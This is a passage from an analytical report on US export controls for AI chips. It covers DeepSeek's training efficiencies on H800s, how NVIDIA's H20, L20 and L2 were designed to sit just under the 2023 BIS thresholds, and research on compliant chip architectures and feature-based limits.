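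DeepSeek's engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Without this limit, a token whose eight experts were on eight different servers would have to cross the slow InfiniBand network eight times. With it, the data crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. By DeepSeek's figures, NVLink on the H800 achieves about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, roughly three to four times as much as InfiniBand, so it can forward the data to an average of 3.2 experts per server without becoming the bottleneck. Across four servers, the model could use up to 13 experts per token, instead of eight, with the same communication overhead.

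To hide the remaining communication, DeepSeek developed a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs a batch of text on its way forward through the layers with another batch on its way back, so that the chip can compute for one while it moves data for the other. Each H800 has 132 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek assigned 20 of them to communication and wrote custom low-level instructions to keep those 20 from disturbing the rest. If the other 112 do all the computing, it takes up to 18 percent longer, much less than the doubling that communication would otherwise have caused. DualPipe also keeps two copies of the model's weights. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work found a way to remove the two-directional part of the schedule, which is what requires the second copy.

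Finally, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications and for the data it sent to the experts, which halved the outgoing traffic compared with 16 bits. It kept the experts' output at 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so total traffic to and from the experts fell by a quarter. In trials on two smaller models, 8-bit training changed the loss, the measure of prediction error, by less than 0.25 percent.

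The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, mostly for pre-training, the main stage, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. At the servers' maximum power, the full training would have used about 3.6 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other overhead. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

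Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, or 43.7 percent of its 16-bit peak. That percentage somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did most of the multiplication at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high. The chips were still idle for about a tenth of each training step because of gaps in the pipeline.

These figures do not show how much time the slower NVLink added to training. DeepSeek would have had to train the same model on H100s to measure that. It did compare two layouts of the InfiniBand network, which performed almost identically, but both connected H800s.

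Links also matter for running the finished model, though mostly links that the 2022 limit did not restrict. For decoding, DeepSeek spread the model over at least 320 chips and sent data to the experts directly over InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this network limits each user to a theoretical maximum of about 67 tokens per second, even if computation adds no delay. The theoretical maximum would be about 1,200 with NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system that connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction.

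### Did the limit prompt the efficiency?

One reading of this history is that the export limit forced DeepSeek to find better methods, and its engineers lend this some support. Zhao and colleagues call the loss of NVLink bandwidth a significant challenge and present several of their choices as answers to it. The clearest case is tensor parallelism, which they abandoned because it suffers most from slow NVLink.

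The other choices are weaker evidence. Restricting each token to four servers helps because NVLink is faster than the network between servers. NVLink's rated speed is four times the network's on the H800 and nine times on the H100, so the restriction should be at least as useful on the H100. The eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards in each server were standard equipment, although Zhao and colleagues say they fitted them to compensate for the slower NVLink. NVIDIA's own DGX H100 also has eight such connections for its chips.

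DualPipe would also be useful without the export limit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it reduces idle time even when communication is light. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the theoretical speed of arithmetic, which is useful on any chip that supports them, and NVIDIA had already announced hardware support for a similar technique in its next generation. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the amount of arithmetic needed, although the H800 had kept its full arithmetic speed under the 2022 limit. A company that pays by the chip-hour would want all of these savings even if its links were fast.

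A chip shortage could have pushed DeepSeek toward efficiency more strongly than slow links did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They do not name the constraints. The 2022 rule allowed NVIDIA to sell H800s freely, so the more likely cause is the October 2023 rule, which ended those sales and limited how many chips DeepSeek could buy.

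The evidence therefore supports only a modest version of the first reading. The link limit probably changed how DeepSeek divided the work and made it more urgent to overlap communication with computation, but most of the savings would have been worth pursuing on H100s too. Fourteen months before DeepSeek published its results, BIS had already concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models and had dropped the link condition.

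## A Chinese-market chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory: the H20

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced limits that covered the A800 and H800. The new limits were based only on arithmetic speed, measured per chip and per square millimeter of silicon, and not on the links between chips. About three weeks later, news emerged of the H20, another NVIDIA chip for China. It has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but faster memory and equally fast links.

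### The October 2023 conditions

The 2023 press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributes the removal of the interconnect bandwidth condition to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the 2022 rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the condition, but the revised entry does not include it. Under that entry, a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a license, whatever the chip's interconnect bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*, NVIDIA could no longer freely sell Chinese buyers the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S or RTX 4090 graphics card.

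A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to get around. NVIDIA could in principle have divided the H100's circuits among four dies of about 204 square millimeters, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and sold them as separate chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security prevented this by also limiting performance density. Each small chip would have the same density as the H100, 19.4, which is more than three times the highest density threshold.

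The stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if their density is at least 5.92. The other part, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to under 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 to under 5.92. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are covered only if they are designed or marketed for data centers, which exempts most consumer graphics cards. BIS considered the 3A090.b chips less powerful but still good enough for a well-funded buyer to train large AI systems. These were the data center chips that an exporter could sell after notifying BIS, unless BIS objected.

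### Why a bigger die helps

The density conditions in effect set a minimum die area, about 750 square millimeters for a TPP just under 2,400. At 2,400, the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6, so the minimum area doubles to 1,500 square millimeters. Standard chip factories cannot print a single die larger than about 858 square millimeters, so a single-die chip is effectively limited to a TPP just under 2,400, half the headline threshold of 4,800.

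The applicable die area excludes planar silicon, so a maker cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap dies from an old production line. But the area includes circuits that the maker has switched off. Disabling arithmetic units therefore lowers the TPP without changing the area, which lowers the density too.

The H20's arithmetic performance would fit on about 122 square millimeters at the H100's performance density, although a real chip would need more area for its memory connections and links. Such a chip would fall under 3A090.a. Because the actual H20 spreads the same performance over an 814-square-millimeter die, it needs no license under that entry. The rule favors a chip that uses several times as much advanced silicon for the same arithmetic performance.

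This is partly how the density limit is supposed to work. It makes arithmetic expensive, because a buyer who wants as much as one H100 provides has to pay for almost seven full-size dies, along with their packages and memory. BIS justified the limit by citing the number of chips a buyer could combine, and the extra electricity use is a side effect.

### Three chips, each just under a threshold

The first report of the new chips came on November 9, 2023, eight days before the rule took effect. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that NVIDIA already had samples of the H20 and two smaller products, the L20 and L2, and was "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. The specifications that Tom's Hardware published came from a leaked slide.

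The H20 performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is 2,368 at either precision. Wccftech, relaying specifications from Patel and colleagues, reported that it uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100, which gives a density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The H20 compares with the four conditions as follows.

- The TPP is less than half of 4,800, so the first condition of 3A090.a does not apply.
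- The TPP is above 1,600, but the density is less than half of 5.92, so the second does not apply either.
- The density falls within the range of 1.6 to 5.92, so only the TPP keeps the H20 out of the first condition of 3A090.b. It is 32 points below 2,400, a margin of 1.3 percent.
- The TPP is above 1,600, so only the density keeps the H20 out of the last condition. It is 9 percent below 3.2. On a die of 740 square millimeters or less, the same chip would have been covered.

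The L20 and L2 come just as close to other thresholds. The table is based on the assumption, which Tom's Hardware also made, that these chips use the AD102 and AD104 dies from NVIDIA's graphics cards.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Threshold it narrowly avoids | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 | 2% |
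| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The L20 and L2 are cards for lighter work. They have no NVLink, and their memory bandwidths are 864 and 300 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of the H20's.

NVIDIA gave up a lot of arithmetic speed to keep the H20 outside both parts of the entry. A chip with the H100's die and a TPP of 4,799 would have a density of 5.90, just low enough for 3A090.b. NVIDIA could have offered that chip, which would be twice as fast as the H20, if it had been willing to notify BIS and risk an objection. Presumably it preferred a slower chip that it could ship without notifying BIS.

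### The H100 and the H20 side by side

The H20 column comes from the slide. The H100 column comes from NVIDIA's data sheet, with the speeds that assume sparsity cut in half. Tom's Hardware compared the H20's 148 trillion operations per second with 1,979 trillion for the H100, but the H100 figure assumes sparsity, so the comparison doubles the real gap.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
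| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 15% |
| 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 67 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 119% |
| NVLink (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 400 | 57% |

On the H20, NVIDIA cut arithmetic speed by 85 percent, but power fell by only 43 percent. Memory and links also use power, and NVIDIA did not slow them down.

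A buyer needs 15,830 ÷ 2,368, or about 6.7, H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. At 400 watts each, they draw up to 2,674 watts, 3.8 times the H100's 700. Matching the H100's memory bandwidth, however, takes only 3,350 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.84, of an H20, which corresponds to 335 watts, a little less than half the H100's power.

The first ratio is more reliable because chips doing heavy arithmetic run close to their rated power. During decoding, much of the H100's processor is idle, so the chip probably draws well under 700 watts, which would make the H20's actual saving smaller than the one calculated from the ratings.

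*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Chinese orders for the H20 in 2025 averaged about $12,300 per chip. At that price, enough H20s to match one H100's arithmetic would cost about $82,000, while matching its memory bandwidth would cost about $10,300.

### Servers, racks and a fixed supply

The processors, network cards and fans in NVIDIA's DGX H100 need 4.6 kilowatts. If an H20 server has the same parts, it draws up to 7.8 kilowatts in all. This estimate may be slightly high, since cooler chips need less fan power. The table again uses the air-cooled 1-megawatt hall, which has about 643 kilowatts for GPU servers. It assumes that each rack can hold and cool up to 40.8 kilowatts of servers, enough for four H100 servers or five H20 servers.

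| | H100 | H20, same power | H20, same arithmetic | H20, same memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power (megawatts) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.64 |
| Servers | 63 | 82 | 422 | 53 |
| Chips | 504 | 656 | 3,376 | 424 |
| Racks | 16 | 17 | 85 | 11 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 499 | 97 | 500 | 63 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,690 | 2,620 | 13,500 | 1,700 |

To match the arithmetic of an H100 site, an H20 site needs 5.1 times the power, more than the 3.8 times calculated from the chips' power ratings alone, because each additional server has its own processors, fans and power-supply losses. At equal memory bandwidth, the same overhead reduces the H20 site's power saving from about half to about a third. Cooling the 422 H20 servers needed for equal arithmetic would take roughly 14,500 cubic meters of air per minute, compared with 2,800 for the 63 H100 servers.

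An operator limited to 1 megawatt cannot make up for the H20's slower arithmetic by buying more chips. The hall holds 82 H20 servers, which provide about a fifth of the arithmetic of the H100 servers they replace, but 55 percent more memory bandwidth for decoding.

The H20 also suits older buildings. A rack position with 16 kilowatts of cooling can hold one H100 server or two H20 servers. The two H20 servers provide 2.4 times as much memory bandwidth as the one H100 server, without liquid cooling.

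### Answering questions on an H20

Patel and colleagues reported that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running large language models. Somala's *Ban the H20* reported that it produced 20 percent more tokens per second at peak, with a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens when serving few users at once. The 20 percent figure almost exactly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, so it describes decoding speed and does not measure prefill.

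In the earlier example of a model with 30 billion 16-bit weights, prefill for a 2,000-token prompt takes at least 0.12 seconds on an H100 and 0.81 seconds on an H20. Decoding then takes about 18 milliseconds per token on the H100 and 15 on the H20. The H20 starts decoding 0.69 seconds later but gains about 3 milliseconds with every token, so it finishes first if the answer is longer than about 240 tokens. This makes it a good match for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, but a poor one for summarizing a long document in three sentences.

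Even when operators decode for many users at once, the H20 has more arithmetic capacity than it needs. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) analyzes 16 H20s running a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion weights. An H20 can perform about 74 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, while an H100 can perform about 590. Decoding for 64 users with this model requires only about 11 operations per byte. When the H20 uses 80 percent of its memory bandwidth, its arithmetic units run at 12 percent of their peak. An H100's would run at about 1.5 percent, so all the arithmetic capacity NVIDIA removed to make the H20 would have been idle in this job.

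The larger memory can matter more than the bandwidth. Stored at 8 bits per weight, a model of this size fills about 671 gigabytes. That fits in the 768 gigabytes of a server with eight H20s, but not in the 640 gigabytes of one with eight H100s. Holding the model therefore takes at least one H20 server, at 7.8 kilowatts, or two H100 servers, at 20.4 kilowatts in total.

Memory also limits how many conversations the chips can handle at once. By Liu's calculation, 16 H20s that share every conversation through tensor parallelism run out of memory at about 70 conversations of 8,000 tokens, because each chip must keep a full copy of the cached data for all of them. If each chip keeps only its own conversations and the group shares just the experts, there is room for about 644. Liu had not yet checked these capacities against measurements. But a single user gets answers 2.4 times as fast with tensor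 parallelism. The research group LMSYS and the Chinese company Ant Group chose separate conversations for decoding on their 16 H20s, while the production cluster that Liu modeled uses tensor parallelism.

### Sales

Somala cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that NVIDIA made over 1 million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. In spring 2025, IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 1 million H20s were in China and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered roughly 1.3 million more for over $16 billion.

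How much computing power that order represented depends on the work. The 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. IFP called the order more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, which had some 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. That is correct for the number of chips, but the order's combined arithmetic speed would have been about the same as Colossus's.

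At 7.8 kilowatts per server, the whole order would need about 1.3 gigawatts, not counting cooling. H100s with the same total arithmetic speed would need about 0.25 gigawatts, and H100s with the same total memory bandwidth would need about 2 gigawatts.

IFP also argued that the sales probably broke the separate rule on supercomputers, because to stay below its threshold the buyers would have had to divide the chips among some 500 data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700. The 2,700 figure is based on the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened form of 32-bit arithmetic. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the limit would be about 4,500 chips per system. The choice doesn't affect the argument, because both limits are small for a company that orders hundreds of thousands of chips. Soon after IFP published, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China.

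### Training on H20s: Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Tencent, a Chinese internet and games company, released the language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a statement in the project's documentation that Tencent trained the model on H20s. The published training code is consistent with this. It requires recent NVIDIA data center chips in servers of eight, connected by InfiniBand, but the paper acknowledges that the code cannot distinguish an H20 from an A100. IFP wrote more cautiously that Tencent "may have used" H20s.

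Gupta and colleagues describe how Tencent used its chips efficiently to train Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3. Tencent did much of the arithmetic at 16 bits instead of 32. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library divided the weights, the corrections to them and other values used in training among all the chips, so that no chip had to store everything. The chips exchanged data directly, without passing it through the servers' general-purpose processors.

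None of this shows that the H20 is a good chip for training. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many chips Tencent used, for how long, or how much electricity they consumed. They also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which matches neither its arithmetic speed (15 percent of the H100's) nor its memory bandwidth (119 percent). IFP calculated that training would have taken at least four months if Tencent had kept its cluster below the supercomputer threshold.

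DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours. H20s running at the same share of their peak speed would need 18.6 million. The servers would use about 18 gigawatt-hours of electricity instead of at most 3.6, and a cluster of 2,048 chips would take about a year to do what took DeepSeek less than two months.

In practice the H20 would do somewhat better than that, because its links are fast relative to its arithmetic. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing one layer, the H800s spent more than half their time waiting for each other. H20s would take about 6.1 milliseconds for the layer and spend less than a tenth of that time waiting. This would make them three times slower than H800s at this task, rather than 6.7 times. Dropping the link condition thus partly offset the limit on arithmetic. It also made H20s easier to program in large groups, since engineers have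 less need for schedules like DualPipe to hide communication.

### Whether chip limits are futile

Gupta and colleagues concluded from the Tencent case that limits on hardware do not work. They argued that better software lets companies train leading models on chips that the rules allow, and that Chinese companies get restricted chips anyway. Some stockpiled them before the rules changed. Others bought them on illegal markets or through subsidiaries, or rented them from cloud companies. On this view, chipmakers respond to every new threshold with a chip just below it, so the government is always catching up.

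The history of the H800 and H20 supports the last point. The argument from software is weaker because most of these savings also work on an H100. A company with H100s can use the savings to train a better model than before, so a company with H20s stays behind even as both improve. Aarne and Petrie (2025) give this reply to efficiency arguments in general in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect companies with more computing power to stay ahead, and they think governments need to control only the most capable systems at any given time.

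Efficiency would offset the limits only if Chinese companies were more efficient than American ones and kept their methods secret. Somala suggests something like this, calculating that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would outweigh a 15-fold shortage of hardware. But DeepSeek published its main methods, so American companies can use them too.

Somala and IFP agreed with Gupta and colleagues that the thresholds had missed something important, but they wanted tighter limits. They argued against the H20 on the grounds that companies had changed how they build AI. BIS had designed its rules around training, at a time when running a model mattered mainly to its customers. By 2025, developers were using finished models to write training data for new ones. They were also using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces enormous numbers of answers to tasks and improves based on their scores.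 Reasoning models also gave better answers when they could produce more tokens first. All of this involves a great deal of decoding, and the H20, the best chip China could legally buy, decoded faster than a chip the United States had banned.

IFP added that China had no good substitute. It estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 percent of the H100's performance in running models, and it expected Huawei to have enough parts for only about a million. It also argued that NVIDIA could sell everything it made, so each H20 took up factory capacity that could have gone to American buyers. An export chip with a small die would have used much less of that capacity, but because of the density limit, an H20 needs as much advanced silicon as an H100, unless NVIDIA can use defective dies that it would otherwise throw away.

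Somala thought delay would be especially harmful for chips that run models, because they remain useful longer than training chips. Export limits already take one or two years to have their full effect, since buyers keep using the chips they already have. IFP proposed limiting memory bandwidth, or extending the limits to any data center chip packaged with export-controlled high-bandwidth memory.

The strength of this case depends partly on the models' design. As Somala acknowledges, DeepSeek developed a method that shrinks the stored results of a conversation by over 90 percent. The chip then has less to read from memory, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit in short and medium-length conversations, and the H100 again outperforms the H20. The H20 keeps its advantage in long conversations, which are common in reasoning and in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps).

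Aarne and Petrie viewed the October 2023 limits more favorably, writing in April 2025 that the limits appeared to have covered the relevant chips and that widespread smuggling had replaced legal workarounds. They proposed chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying how people use them, and cited the US limits as evidence that governments can define AI chips well enough for this purpose.

They have a good case on training. If H20s had been an adequate substitute, buyers would have had little reason to pay smugglers for H100s. According to IFP, DeepSeek's chief executive also said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But a definition that covers the right chips doesn't prevent smuggling, so Gupta and colleagues' point about illegal purchases still stands. For running models, the legal workaround still existed. When Aarne and Petrie published, Chinese companies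 already had about a million H20s, which NVIDIA had sold them without breaking the chip limits.

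## A Princeton study of the best chips the rules allow

NVIDIA made the H20 by cutting down an existing die, but a company could instead design every part of a chip for the export limits from the start. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Princeton engineers Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for designs that comply with the US limits on TPP, interconnect bandwidth and performance density, and predicted how fast each would run a large language model. The optimized designs were 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decoding than the comparison chip.

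They call that chip a "restricted device baseline", which apparently means a chip whose export the rules restrict. If so, a designer could obey the limits and still outperform a chip that BIS meant to stop. The prefill gain is plausible only if the compliant designs are about as fast at arithmetic as the baseline. The 2022 rule would have allowed that for a baseline like the A100, which was only 4 percent above the rule's arithmetic threshold. Under the 2023 rule, a single-die data center chip that falls outside the entry has less than half the A100's TPP.

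### Testing a chip that nobody has built

Engineers compare designs like these by simulation. Ning and Wentzlaff had both helped build a simulator for this kind of search, described a year earlier in *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024). Its user describes a chip with a short list of numbers covering its cores, buffers, clock rate, memory and links. Each core is divided into lanes, and each lane contains a systolic array (a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbors) and a vector unit for simpler arithmetic. Each core also has a small local buffer for data it is about to use, and all the cores share a larger global buffer.

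TPP depends on only a few of these numbers. At 16 bits,

TPP = 2 × 16 × clock rate × cores × lanes per core × multipliers per array,

with the clock rate in trillions of cycles per second. The A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second and has 108 cores with four lanes each, and Zhang and colleagues model each array as 16 by 16 multipliers. That gives a TPP of about 4,990, which matches the data sheet. With 103 cores the TPP would be 4,759, and with 51 cores it would be 2,356. Buffers and memory do not enter the formula, so a designer who has to give up cores can still improve everything around them.

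The simulator splits each large multiplication into tiles that fit in the buffers, estimates the time for each tile, tests thousands of ways of dividing the work, and picks the fastest. Simulating four A100s running GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes about 16 minutes on one core of an ordinary processor. Zhang and colleagues checked the predictions against real NVIDIA and Google hardware and found average errors of 0.7 percent for prefill and 7.5 percent for decoding. The predicted 27 percent gain in decoding is well outside that error, but nobody can check it on hardware because the chip exists only in the simulator.

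### Which parts of the chip help

Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of the A100 at a time. In their test, four chips ran GPT-3 on eight 2,048-token prompts at once.

Raising the memory bandwidth from 2,000 to 3,200 gigabytes per second made decoding 26 percent faster and prefill 3.5 percent faster. Ning and Wentzlaff found gains of 27 and 4 percent, so faster memory alone could explain nearly all of their result, though their best designs may differ from the baseline in other ways. Memory is the obvious place to look for a gain, since neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds limited its speed.

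A larger local buffer speeds up prefill, up to a point, because it holds larger tiles, which keep the multipliers busy. Increasing the buffer from 64 to 192 kilobytes per core sped up prefill by 18 percent, but increasing it further to 1,024 kilobytes added only 0.2 percent. Decoding sped up by 0.5 percent over the whole range. The A100 already has 192 kilobytes per core, so a larger buffer would help it little.

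Cutting arithmetic performance has the opposite pattern. The table below compares three of the simulated designs, all with the A100's memory bandwidth. The first is the A100's die with all 128 cores working (NVIDIA sells it with 108). The TPP and density figures are calculated from the formula and the simulated die areas, and the times are relative to the full die.

| Design | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Position under the 2023 entry | Prefill time | Decoding time |
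|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full die | 5,914 | 826 | 7.2 | 3A090.a | 1 | 1 |
| Half the arithmetic | 2,957 | 478 | 6.2 | 3A090.a | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| A quarter of the arithmetic | 1,478 | 477 | 3.1 | outside | 3.25 | 1.001 |

The two smaller designs have almost the same area and decode equally fast, but one falls under the strictest part of the entry and the other is exempt from the whole entry. Like the H20, the exempt chip is slower almost only in prefill.

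### What a larger die costs

In the dissertation that includes this research, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning (2025) calls the current rules "counterintuitive" for chip designers, who normally try to minimize power and die area. The clearest example is the density limit, which rewards larger dies.

The half-arithmetic design shows how much extra silicon this can take. If its maker removed 13 more of its 64 cores, the TPP would fall to 2,356, but the die would then have to be larger than 736 square millimeters to keep the density below 3.2. The chip would otherwise need less than 478, so more than a third of the die would be there only for compliance. The designer could fill the space with buffers, but the simulations suggest this would add almost no speed.

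Factories make dies on round silicon wafers, usually 300 millimeters across. A wafer fits about 117 dies of 478 square millimeters, or about 71 of 736 square millimeters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 478-square-millimeter die costs $80 and the full 826-square-millimeter die costs $151. These figures almost exactly equal a wafer price of $9,350 divided by the number of dies that fit, so they seem to leave out defects. Calculated the same way, the 736-square-millimeter die costs about $131, or $51 more than the efficient 478-square-millimeter die.

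Defects add to the extra cost of a larger die, because it is more likely to contain one. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 62 percent of the smaller dies would be perfect but only 48 percent of the larger ones, and a perfect die would cost about $129 at the smaller size and $274 at the larger. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a maker can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest, and much of the silicon on a compliant die does not have to work. Zhang and colleagues suggest salvaging faulty dies in this way for chips that only run models.

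Even the higher figure, $145, is small next to the price of an AI chip. Zhang and colleagues put the A100's 80 gigabytes of HBM at $560, and Chinese buyers were paying about $12,300 for an H20 in 2025. The die estimates are for an older, cheaper manufacturing process than the H20's and leave out packaging and design, but even a die cost several times higher would not deter a buyer. The loss of factory output is more serious. When wafers are scarce, getting 71 chips from each instead of 117 cuts the total supply of chips by 39 percent.

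### Limiting features as well as speed

Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators decide what a chip should be bad at, then limit the features that determine this as well as the chip's theoretical speed. They tested how well different limits predict a chip's performance on real work. With the best combination of limits, the distribution of the designs' predicted performance was up to 42.4 times narrower than with a limit on theoretical speed alone.

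In an invented example, a regulator simulates 100 chips, all with a TPP of 2,300. Their memory speeds differ, so their decoding speeds range from 10 to 94.8 tokens per second, a spread of 84.8. TPP is therefore almost useless for predicting how well one of these chips decodes. Among the chips with a memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second, decoding speeds range from 49 to 51, a spread of 2, which is 42.4 times narrower (84.8 ÷ 2).

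A narrower distribution makes a limit more predictable, so the regulator can restrict the chips it wants to control and leave more of the others alone. The regulator still has to decide where to set the limit. The ratio also depends on which designs are compared. If none of the imaginary chips had slow memory, the first spread would be smaller, and so would the improvement. The figure of 42.4 is also the best case among the combinations that Ning and Wentzlaff tried.

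Real chips support the basic point, however. The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die and have the same TPP, but the H200 runs models better, which IFP attributes to its larger and more advanced memory. TPP can also exaggerate differences between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's B300, the fastest chip in their data, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip that NVIDIA could freely sell to China before the United States agreed to H200 exports. But the B300 has only 2.8 times as much memory.

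### A chip for games

Ning and Wentzlaff argue that a rule based on chip features could replace the 2023 rule's separate treatment of chips designed or marketed for data centers. Such a rule could define chips that run games well but are inherently poor at AI, and chipmakers could then sell those chips freely.

Such a chip is possible because graphics and AI use partly different circuits. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, many GPUs have texture units and ray tracing cores, which calculate the appearance of surfaces and light. Most AI arithmetic runs on separate matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. In the simulator's description of the A100, each lane has a matrix unit with 256 multipliers and a vector unit 32 numbers wide. A similar chip without matrix units would therefore do matrix arithmetic about an eighth as fast and have a TPP of roughly 620. Its maker could leave the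 graphics circuits unchanged and use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, which would also slow decoding.

This protection is harder to remove than a software lock, because a buyer cannot switch on circuits that aren't there. But a rule that removed the matrix units would also make the card worse at games, because many recent games use them to turn a low-resolution picture into a sharper one. Smaller matrix units would be a compromise, but the regulator would then have to decide how much AI performance a game needs.

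### Designing around the new limits

A limit on the size of a chip's systolic arrays would be easy to work around. Zhang and colleagues compared designs with equal total arithmetic, from 512 arrays of 16 by 16 multipliers to eight arrays of 128 by 128. The design with the largest arrays was 12.4 percent slower at prefill and 1.9 percent slower at decoding, because large arrays are hard to keep full. A designer could comply by using many small arrays, and the chip might even get faster. A cap on buffers would restrict performance a little more, but a larger local buffer improves prefill by 18 percent, which is minor compared with the effect of arithmetic speed.

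Defining such features would also be difficult. Zhang and colleagues treat NVIDIA's and AMD's matrix units as systolic arrays but admit that this may be wrong, since the companies keep the details secret. To limit the internal layout of a core, BIS would need a definition that covers every maker's design and a way to check confidential information. Similar problems led officials to leave memory and links out of the 2006 supercomputer formula.

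A limit on memory bandwidth is easier to define and has a much larger effect on decoding, but designers could still partly avoid it by adding memory capacity. Zhang and colleagues simulated a chip with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory at half the A100's bandwidth. The extra capacity let it handle over 12 times as many conversations at once, and it produced 42 percent more tokens per second on average than the full A100 die. But it took about nine times as long to finish an answer. That delay would annoy someone using a chatbot but would hardly matter to a company generating training data overnight.

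That design has a TPP of about 11,800, so the existing limit on arithmetic would cover it. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) proposes a chip that would be harder to restrict, with less arithmetic, less bandwidth, more memory capacity and no HBM. It would produce tokens slowly for each user and would not suit the largest data centers, but it could run advanced models cheaply for smaller operators. Its makers would also avoid the shortage of HBM. A combined limit on arithmetic and bandwidth would not cover such a chip unless regulators set both thresholds very low.

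Companies can also divide the work between two kinds of chip. *SPAD* (2025) describes how to turn one design into a chip for prefill and another for decoding that can share most of their software. Whether this gets around a limit on arithmetic and memory depends on how the regulator combines the two conditions. If a chip needs a license only when both are fast, as with arithmetic and links in the 2022 rule, neither chip needs one. If either is enough, both chips need a license, but so do many others that are fast in only one of the two.

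Changes in technology could also make a feature limit outdated. NVIDIA now offers the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that hold data in on-chip memory. That memory has a combined bandwidth of 40 million gigabytes per second, or about 156,000 per chip, nearly 40 times the H20's. A limit on the speed of external memory would not count any of this bandwidth. The arithmetic limit would still cover these chips, since each performs about 1,230 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP above 4,800 even if these are only 4-bit operations.

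The United States already tests for chip features in another part of its controls. Chip factories have to check designs for HBM and for more than 50 billion transistors, as signs that a customer may be trying to evade the rules. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that this works much less well for general-purpose processors, because they rarely include HBM. A feature that identifies today's AI chips can therefore miss other hardware that does AI work.

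On this evidence, memory bandwidth is the strongest candidate for an additional limit, and the finer details of a core are poor candidates. Ning and Wentzlaff's case for combining measures holds without those details, but it depends on regulators revising the combination as models and chips change, as they have had to do with limits on speed.

### Power, cooling and many chips

Ning and Wentzlaff's main results cover how fast chips run models and how much the chips cost. They do not include electricity, which is a large part of what a compliant design costs a data center. *LLMCompass* models time, die area and cost, but not power.

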